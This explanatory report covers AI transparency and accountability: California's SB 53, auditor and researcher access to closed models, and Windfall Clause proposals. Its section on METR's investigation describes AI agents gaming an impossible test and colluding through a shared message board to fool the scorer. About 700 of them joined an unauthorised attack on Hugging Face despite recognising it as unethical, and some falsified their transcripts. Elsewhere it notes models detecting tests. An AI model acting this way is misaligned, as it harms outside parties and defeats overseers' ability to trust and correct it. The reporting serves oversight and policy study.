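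Employees can tell regulators what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting serious dangers or violations to the attorney general or federal authorities. Late amendments narrowed this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on another team who discovers an accident the company has hidden has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

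### Scarce experts and industry influence

Even a complete report is of little use to officials who cannot understand it. Regulators have missed important developments before. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not cover general-purpose models. Reports under SB 53 go to an office that also handles earthquakes and wildfires.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53 as letting companies design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the state has relied more on trust than on verification. The paper recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials could also hire outside auditors for some of the technical work, but would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad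 audit.

People with the right skills often move between companies, research groups and government. Three people who worked on "Trust but Verify" have since moved, one to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Such moves give regulators knowledge they badly need, but also mean that officials may be dealing with former colleagues or possible future employers.

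Companies have also influenced the laws more directly. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. For example, according to CSIS, legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement. CSIS found that states had generally passed modest laws close to what companies were already doing, while stricter bills failed. This could reflect industry influence, or legislators' caution about a technology they did not yet understand well.

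OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). An accident can change a company's position, and it may later want a weaker law again. This is a reason for legislators to listen to companies about what is practical but decide for themselves what companies must report.

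### Leaks and competing authorities

An authority that collects reports about dangerous abilities becomes a target for spies and criminals. Kolt and colleagues want developers to send their reports securely, and suggest that developers could tell only some government bodies about dangerous abilities. But every restriction on who sees a report makes it harder to connect similar incidents reported to different agencies.

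A company may soon have to report the same accident several times. From January 2027, it could have to report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and also meet the EU's separate deadlines. California's SB 53 offers a sensible way to reduce this duplication. The state can accept compliance with a federal incident rule instead if that rule is at least as strict, even if the company then sends nothing to California.

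The federal government may override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress put the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A single federal system would save companies work and might attract better experts. But it would leave no other authority to act if federal officials lost interest, and in 2026 California, not the federal government, sued OpenAI.

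Authorities in different countries can help one another if they trust each other with confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's Act allows the Commission and member states to share such information with other countries under an agreement. Until such agreements exist, European officials might know about an accident that could also happen in the United States but be unable to give American officials the details.

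### An authority the public cannot check

Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about it. The FBI declined to comment. The public therefore could not tell whether the government knew about the attack before the announcement or whether it had responded well.

California's system has the same weakness. At the August hearing on the attack, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the legislators responsible for the subject cannot tell, the public is unlikely to be able to. The yearly summaries will help somewhat, but a summary that lists no incidents could mean that companies had been careful, that the threshold was too high, or that incidents had gone unreported.

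Regulators can reveal more without publishing dangerous details, such as how many reports they received, how long companies took to send them, and how often officials asked for changes. Information does not have to stay secret just because a government collected it. In 2023 the British government asked several leading AI companies about their safety practices and published details of the answers.

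Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies directly. They observe that employees of rival companies, academics and online sceptics asked useful questions about the Hugging Face attack within days. Most of them worked outside government and could help only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published some of the facts.

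## Research and auditing without public weights

Outsiders can learn much more if a company lets them work with its closed models and read its records. The access they need depends on what they want to find out. A researcher studying how a model answers medical questions only has to send it questions, while one studying why a company released a faulty model needs internal documents and interviews with staff.

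### Matching access to the research

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts to a model and read its output. White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model and see everything inside it, including the weights and the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt). Grey-box access falls in between. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the company built and uses the model.

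| What researchers want to know | What they need | Do published weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | The ability to send many prompts | Yes |
| Whether further training would bring out a dangerous ability | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| How the model arrives at its answers | Activations, and the ability to change them | Yes |
| What the model learned from | Training data | No |
| How the company tested the model and handled problems | Logs, internal test results, interviews with staff | No |

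For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed twelve researchers. They found that people who tested models' behaviour could do much of their work through an ordinary API. Alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend, relied heavily on fine-tuning, and none of the alignment papers they reviewed had used an API. Interpretability researchers needed the most access.

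Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access. In seven of the twelve interviews, researchers said that abilities that appear only in the largest models were hard to study. Open models have since come much closer to the best closed ones, so this is less of a problem than it was in 2023.

Researchers can also misread their results if they know too little about a model. One researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the company had not trained the model that way.

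### Why sending prompts is not enough

As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box. Casper and colleagues argue that such audits cannot be rigorous. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they can find faults but cannot prove that there are none. A company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because the explanations often do not match how it reached those answers.

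Auditors with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently because they can calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers across many sample conversations. An auditor with access to the model's activations can check them for any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless answers, though it depends on interpretability methods that are still imperfect.

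*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box testing, which shows how the system would behave in practice, works on any type of model and carries less risk of a leak. These are good reasons to start with black-box tests, but they do not answer the objection that such tests miss hidden faults. That objection has become stronger now that, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

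A weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had. Auditors would also need to agree on what the terms for access mean. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts training data and development documents as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not.

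### Research APIs

A research API gives approved researchers more than ordinary customers get, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Bucknall and Trager recommend that it provide:

- information about the model's size, training and data
- the model's probabilities for each possible next token
- fine-tuning
- old versions of a model, so that others can repeat a study
- families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size

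They left out access to weights and activations because these are sensitive and interpretability methods were immature in 2023. Their API would therefore do little for interpretability researchers.

Casper and colleagues propose a more powerful version. A researcher would write a program to analyse the model, and the developer would run it on its own computers and return the results without releasing the weights. The researcher could first test the program on a mock model.

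Someone who sees enough activations in the results can work out the weights approximately. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse some requests, but it could also use security as an excuse to block an embarrassing study. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes.

Bucknall and Trager would give the deepest access only to the most trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. This reduces the risk of leaks but may prevent researchers from publishing the evidence for their findings.

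### Vetted downloads and visits

A developer can also send the weights to a few vetted groups, who can then study them however they like without asking the developer to approve each experiment. But the developer has to trust every recipient's security, and Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after Meta shared it with approved researchers. Vetted downloads therefore suit models whose leak would do limited harm, or recipients who can protect the weights as well as the developer does.

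Auditors can instead work at the company's offices, on its own machines. This gives them more flexibility than an API would, and the weights never leave the building. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They think auditors need not be a greater security risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

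In a Google-supported project for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts on the security risks of giving evaluators access to AI models. They found that developers restrict access because of security worries, which leaves evaluators without information they need. The risks include stolen models, stolen passwords and access that remains active after a project ends. They recommend giving each evaluator only the necessary data, for a fixed time.

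### Bounties and legal protection

A company that offers bounties for reporting problems doesn't have to choose testers in advance, so it may hear from people it wouldn't have thought to invite. But testers with only an ordinary customer's access are unlikely to find deeper faults. The company also decides which reports earn a reward and may decide whether anyone can publish them.

Independent testers also risk being sued or losing their accounts, because companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. A company can remove this threat by promising not to punish testers who act in good faith, for example those who leave other people's data alone and give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main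 federal hacking law, but this does not stop a company from suing or closing an account.

Such a promise would require little of a company and would protect critics whom the company would never invite, but it would not give them deeper access to the model.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 uncovered information that nobody could have learned from published weights. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and questioned nine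 OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a practice program using one specified flaw. But by mistake, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and about 1,200 eventually did.

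The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the group useful information. They had soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they got them, so they looked for ways to fool it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR believes OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade.

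The transcripts also help explain why so many agents joined the attack. The agents recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's work on cheating, and because they generally tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. At least one decided not to, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a page on the forum LessWrong about the report.

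If OpenAI had published the weights of the unreleased model that most of these agents used, outsiders could have tested whether it tended to cheat on impossible tasks, but they could not have used the weights to recover the messages or learn what the agents did in July. METR had the records but could not run the model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. A full investigation would need both the records and the ability to run the model.

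METR's findings have other weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. These agents made several errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had presented a misleading picture. The attacking agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small experiments with falsification.

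### Testing models with their safeguards off

Companies can also give a public body access that would be dangerous to offer everyone. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of three OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. The institute built a simulated company network without deliberately leaving a way in and checked its security design, but both Astra models broke in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

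An ordinary customer could not have learned this, because when an attack through an API fails, the customer can't tell whether the model was incapable of it or the safeguards stopped it. Anyone, including criminals, can run such a test on an open-weight model. OpenAI let the institute measure the danger without giving everyone else the same access.

The test results do not show what a user of the public version could do to a real company, because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Still, the test had some public benefit. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience.

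Hurel and colleagues report that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But *Beyond the Binary* describes such cooperation as voluntary and dependent on each company. Researchers without similar access cannot repeat the tests, so they must trust the institute's account.

### Auditors who need an invitation

METR also depended on the company it was investigating. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

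OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, except for the general terms of the investigation. METR says that, apart from cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits. The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future accidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission shows that even an unpaid auditor can feel pressure from wanting to be invited back.

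OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they reported gaps. Another company might have refused, or chosen a less demanding auditor. A reader on LessWrong wanted OpenAI to give investigators the same access and editorial freedom that US plane crash investigators have. If OpenAI did not, the reader suggested, legislators should consider making investigations of serious incidents compulsory.

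Rules like those for financial auditors could make AI auditors more independent. Casper and colleagues note that auditors of US public companies must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid certain conflicts of interest. Similar rules for AI could accompany legal duties such as the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. These rules would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly auditor, but would not by themselves guarantee the auditor enough access.

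### Few investigators and high costs

Even cooperative companies can host only a limited number of investigators. METR's credits alone cost more than most university groups could spend on six days of work. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation, including how training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months. Single tests can cost far less, as with the $50 attack, but researchers have to repeat them many times to get reliable results. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that the API charges for repeating tests were a barrier.

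Outsiders also have less access to a company's models than its own staff do. *Model access for third-parties* warns that this gap may grow, and argues that outside safety researchers should make closing it one of their top priorities. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, outside researchers will lack the best AI tools for their own work. A company could help by giving more people API credits, but this would make those people more dependent on the company.

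### An independent body to allocate access

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a research programme with an independent mediator. Bucknall and Trager suggest that researchers apply to an intermediary organisation, which would judge each project's value and security. The developer would then provide access.

Besides limiting favouritism, this could let researchers apply once for access to several companies' models, under the same confidentiality and publication rules. But the body would reject some projects, and it would need a law or contract to make companies comply. Bucknall and Trager warn that a badly designed body could strengthen the leading companies or break competition law. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that governments could require companies to let outsiders study widely used models, which would give an allocating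 body real power.

Some existing programmes do part of this job. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's pilot for a national AI research resource began distributing computing time and other donated resources in 2024, including credits for OpenAI's models. This helps with cost but does not require companies to give researchers access to their models' internals. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers the data they need to study risks to society, once national regulators have vetted the researchers. A similar law for AI models could cover activations and test records as well as prompts.

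### Research that still needs the weights

In principle, researchers could do most studies of a finished model without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues compare the techniques that each level of access allows. They conclude that an API able to run any analysis on the developer's computers would support every technique that works on the model itself, except copying the weights. But in 2024 they considered the design of such an API an open problem. An interpretability researcher told Bucknall and Trager that interpretability work currently needed full access to the model's code, which no API could yet provide.

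Some research requires a copy of the weights. Engineers need the files to compress a model to run on a phone or adapt it to a new chip. Researchers also need them to publish an altered model for others to build on, or to test a model on patient records that are not allowed to leave a hospital. Having a copy also protects a study if the developer withdraws the model.

Researchers studying the first and largest stage of training need more than an API or the weights. To find out how different data would have changed a model, they have to train new versions, which takes the original data, code and a lot of computing power. Fully open releases such as Ai2's OLMo help most with this work, although they are less capable than the best closed models.

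For many other projects, researchers can use an open-weight model that is some months behind. For example, they can develop a new interpretability method on Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking Moonshot, but they would need OpenAI's cooperation to use it on GPT-6.2 Astra.

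## Promises to give away extreme profits

A Windfall Clause is a company's binding promise to donate part of any extreme profits. It would share what an AI company earns, whereas audits and research access can show outsiders how the company behaves. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the idea in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, working at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute with OpenAI among their funders. They offered it as a starting point for debate and were not very confident that companies should adopt it.

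### The company and the distributor

The company that makes the promise is the signatory, which could be any firm that might earn a windfall by building or using AI. The other party to the contract is the distributor, an organisation that receives the donations and spends them for the benefit of humanity.

O'Keefe and colleagues outline three bodies that could distribute the profits. A panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics could fund whichever projects do the most good for the money. A trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary. An oversight body could pay teams to apply AI to problems in health, the environment and infrastructure. Because such large sums would attract corruption, the expert panel might require several managers to approve each grant and give an outside organisation the right to sue managers who misuse the money.

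O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a company that signs will also benefit, by gaining goodwill from customers, recruiting socially minded researchers more easily, and facing less risk of heavy taxes or nationalisation. They cite Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

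The promise has the lowest expected cost while a windfall still looks unlikely. A company that can already see enormous profits coming knows what it would give up, and has much less reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues also think people will negotiate more sensibly before some of them become very rich and others resentful.

An early promise to give away extreme profits has to cover circumstances that nobody can predict. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, recommends that the parties postpone some decisions until they know more, and agree in advance on the standards for making them. For example, a Windfall Clause could let an independent body decide whether a new tax on the same profits should replace some of the donations.

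### How much a company would owe

The donation depends on a company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. The profit thresholds rise as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the idea with four brackets, each with a marginal rate that applies only to the profit within that bracket.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Marginal rate | Total owed at the top of the bracket, as a share of gross world product | The same total as a share of profit |
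|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% | 46.8% |

A formula for the whole donation follows from these rates. Let *p* be the company's profit and *D* its donation, both as percentages of gross world product:

- *D* = 0, if *p* is 0.1 or less
- *D* = 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1), if *p* is between 0.1 and 1
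- *D* = 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1), if *p* is between 1 and 10
- *D* = 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10), if *p* is above 10

The 0.009 in the third line is what a company owes on all the profit in the bracket below (1% of 0.9). The 1.809 in the last line is that 0.009 plus 20% of the next 9.

O'Keefe and colleagues work through the case of a company whose profit equals 2% of gross world product. As shares of gross world product, it owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 0.009% on the next 0.9%, and 0.2% on the last 1%. The total is 0.209%, or about a tenth of its profit.

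They also give an example in which a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion that year.

Under these rates, a company is always better off earning more, because each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. When profit passes 1% of gross world product, the company gives away 20 cents of the next dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a 1% rate for the second bracket because a typical large US company already donates about that share of its profit. The 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate, so a company with a windfall would in effect pay a second layer of tax. In an earlier, shorter version, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest releasing companies from the promise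 if tax and donations together became unreasonable.

### What NVIDIA would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that only one company at the time, the state oil producer Saudi Aramco, earned enough to owe anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. They found no company in history that would have reached the 20% rate.

NVIDIA may now earn enough to owe a donation. If it earned $65.3 billion after tax each quarter, its annual profit would be about $261 billion, or 0.22% of a gross world product of roughly $120 trillion. That would put NVIDIA in the second bracket. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $141 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion, or about 0.5% of its profit. If gross world product were $130 trillion, the donation would fall only to $1.3 billion.

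The true figure would be higher, because net income is profit after tax and the clause counts profit before tax. If tax took a sixth of NVIDIA's profit, for example, its profit before tax would be about $313 billion and the donation would be $1.9 billion, still only 0.6% of that profit. NVIDIA would have to earn $1.2 trillion a year, nearly four times the $313 billion, before the 20% rate applied.

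The result is small because O'Keefe and colleagues designed these rates for larger profits than any company has yet made. A clause with these rates would share very little even of profits this large. A company could promise more, but the legal and commercial arguments for signing would then be weaker.

NVIDIA's success also makes it unclear who should sign. The proposal concerns firms that build or use AI systems capable of producing a windfall, but NVIDIA earns most of its money by selling hardware to those firms. If every leading model developer signed but the chipmakers did not, the promise might exclude most of the profits from AI.

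### Why US company law may allow it

Directors must act in their company's interests, which seems to rule out promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, because many large US companies are registered there. Delaware courts let directors make reasonable donations, partly because generosity can earn goodwill. To judge what is reasonable, the courts look at the limit on tax-deductible giving, which was 10% of a company's taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this point, the court approved a gift to a museum that the parties valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income.

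A company with a large windfall could owe far more than that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to share options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. No company of that size could have justified paying its chief executive $5.3 billion, but the options were worth much less when Facebook granted them.

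O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost of the clause as follows. They suppose that in 2019 a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and would then owe $488 billion every year for ever. They reduce each payment by 10% for every year of delay, which gives a present value of about $65 billion. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. (The more usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which makes the cost about $1.1 billion.)

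The result depends heavily on how soon the windfall begins. If it began ten years after signing instead of 41, the same method would give an expected cost of $17 billion. Directors who expected a windfall that soon would find the promise much harder to defend to shareholders. The legal argument is therefore weaker for companies that expect a windfall, although their promises would matter most.

Shareholders would probably have only three years after the signing to challenge the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think a Delaware court would be very unlikely to stop the payments after that, because it would protect a distributor that had done nothing wrong. They admit that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

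### A model of when rivals would sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found a different reason to sign, which is that a clause might make a race between AI companies safer and so leave every company better off. They added the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier mathematical model of such a race.

In the model, each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a company. A rival's safe victory is worth less, depending on what Bova and colleagues call enmity. If enmity is 0.5, a company values a rival's safe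 victory at 0.5, halfway between winning safely and a disaster.

When the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader's best choice of safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% risk of disaster, because a higher safety level would let its rival win.

Under the clause, whichever company wins donates an agreed share of the prize. The losers value the donated part as much as the winner does, so losing is less bad and the leader has less reason to neglect safety. Suppose each company values a prize given entirely to good causes at 0.7. If they all promise to donate 68% of the prize, the leader in the example can choose full safety and still win. Although it keeps less of the prize, its expected result rises from 0.4 to about 0.8 because it no longer risks losing everything.

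Bova and colleagues then consider companies that must decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead. Their typical case has two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2. Without a clause, their formula gives a 23% risk of disaster. Promising to donate the whole prize removes that risk, and the companies would gain from doing so if they valued the donated prize at about 0.6 or more. They become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous, for example when more companies join or their capabilities are closer together.

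O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to lose interest in a clause as a windfall approaches. In Bova and colleagues' model, however, companies often agree to a clause more easily once they know their positions, because they can see the danger and choose a pledge just large enough to remove it. A leader would then want to weaken a strong early promise but would usually still prefer it to no promise. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it could take full safety precautions without a clause. It would gain nothing from the clause, and it is also the company most likely to earn the windfall.

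These results rest on strong assumptions:

- The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.
- The race has one winner.
- A disaster hurts all the companies equally.
- No company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.
- All the competitors are companies, so the model leaves out government projects.

The model also supports much larger donations than the illustrative clause requires. Under that clause, a company that earned 2% of gross world product would give away only about a tenth of its profit. In the typical case, with a donated prize worth 0.7 to each company, pledging a tenth reduces the risk of disaster only from 23% to 21%.

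### Ways to avoid paying

A company could try to keep its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed the windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole group, including those earned abroad. This answer is convincing if the parent company signs, because parent companies already combine their subsidiaries' results in their accounts. If only a subsidiary signed, the group could move profits to the parent company, which the clause would not cover.

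Or a company could pay the money to its shareholders before the distributor asked for it. Delaware companies can pay dividends only out of what remains after they subtract their debts, and a binding donation would be a debt. Dividends also don't reduce the profit used to calculate the donation. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a review of English law by Bridge, then a law student, likewise does not regard dividends as a problem.

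The sale of a valuable AI system is harder to deal with. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that would have to donate two thirds of the profits from its system. If the company sold the system to a firm that had made no such promise, the price would count as profit, and the company would have to donate two thirds of it. Its shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the system was worth.

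This argument assumes that the company donates the same share of the sale price as of the later profits, which may not be true if the rate rises with profit. Suppose nobody yet knows whether a system will produce a windfall, and a buyer pays $1 trillion for the chance. That is less than 1% of gross world product, so a seller with no other profit would owe 1% of the amount above $120 billion, or $8.8 billion. If it kept the system and the windfall came, it would owe 20% or more on a large part of the profit. The company would therefore owe less by selling early.

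Bridge describes another version, in which the company's shareholders receive shares in the buyer instead of cash. They would still profit from the windfall, although the buyer had promised nothing.

A company could also keep its profits low by spending heavily on computers and buildings. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the donation on the company's market value instead, since managers can't easily lower that without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

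### Weak remedies for a broken promise

O'Keefe and colleagues expect US courts to treat the clause as binding. It would be an ordinary contract if the distributor promised something in return, such as publicising the company's donations. US courts have also traditionally been willing to enforce promises to charities. The small payments in the second bracket would also help, because a company that had made them for years would find it hard to deny that it had meant to be bound.

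Bridge is much less confident about English courts. Bridge sees no special difficulty if a company has already earned a windfall and refuses to pay, because the distributor could sue for the overdue money. Bridge does see a problem if the company breaks its promise earlier, for instance by secretly selling the system that would have produced the windfall.

An English court would normally award damages for the donations the distributor had lost. The judge would base the amount on the chance that the windfall would have occurred, ignoring any purely speculative chance. A judge who doubted that one company could earn 1% of gross world product might award very little. The distributor would also struggle to prove its case, since the company would hold most of the evidence.

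The court could instead order the company to do what it had promised. But it would refuse if the promise was purely a gift, if it thought damages were enough, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer. Breaking the promise could therefore be cheaper than keeping it, because the company would face only some chance of paying about as much as it had promised, plus legal fees.

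Bridge suggests several improvements. The contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, or require the company to warn the distributor before selling important technology. The company could also promise special shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something that has no substitute. None of these fully solves the problem. For example, a company would want sceptics on the panel. Bridge thinks the remedies are weak enough to make the clause practically unenforceable in England.

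The parties might avoid some of these difficulties by choosing another country's law. US law, for example, requires parties to every contract to act in good faith, whereas English courts, Bridge notes, are often hostile to such duties. But the rules on damages are similar in many English-speaking countries.

Bridge also sees a small risk under competition law. If several AI companies signed and encouraged others to follow, the British authorities might treat this as an agreement to compete less, which would make the clauses void. Bridge therefore advises companies not to promote the clause heavily. But they would then lose some of the goodwill that O'Keefe and colleagues offer as a reason to sign, and find it harder to recruit every competitor, as Bova and colleagues' model requires.

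O'Keefe and colleagues also admit that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten officials to avoid paying. They suggest giving distributors part of the company, making the company pay the distributors' legal fees, and letting distributors use any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. These measures would help in a dispute if both sides obey the law, but a company willing to defy the courts could also refuse to comply with the measures.

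### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

The nearest thing to a Windfall Clause at a leading AI company was OpenAI's limit on what its investors could earn. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in March 2019 it created a business to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so an investor who had contributed $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

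O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent, although it limited each investor's returns instead of taking a share of the company's profit. The cap could have passed on far more than their illustrative clause, because the nonprofit would have received everything left once every investor and employee had reached their limit.

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each investor and expected later investors' caps to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round, so the 100-fold limit did not apply to it. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The Economist later reported a rule change that would let the cap rise over time. Without the individual contracts, the public could not work out when the nonprofit would start to benefit.

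OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes", and it did so on 28 October 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the new structure removed the cap. Investors strongly influenced this change. The Japanese company SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old structure.

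In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation's stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft got 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to a significant number of additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

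Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would start by committing $25 billion to medical research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. The old cap could not have guaranteed the foundation any money for such work until investors had reached their limits, which might never have happened.

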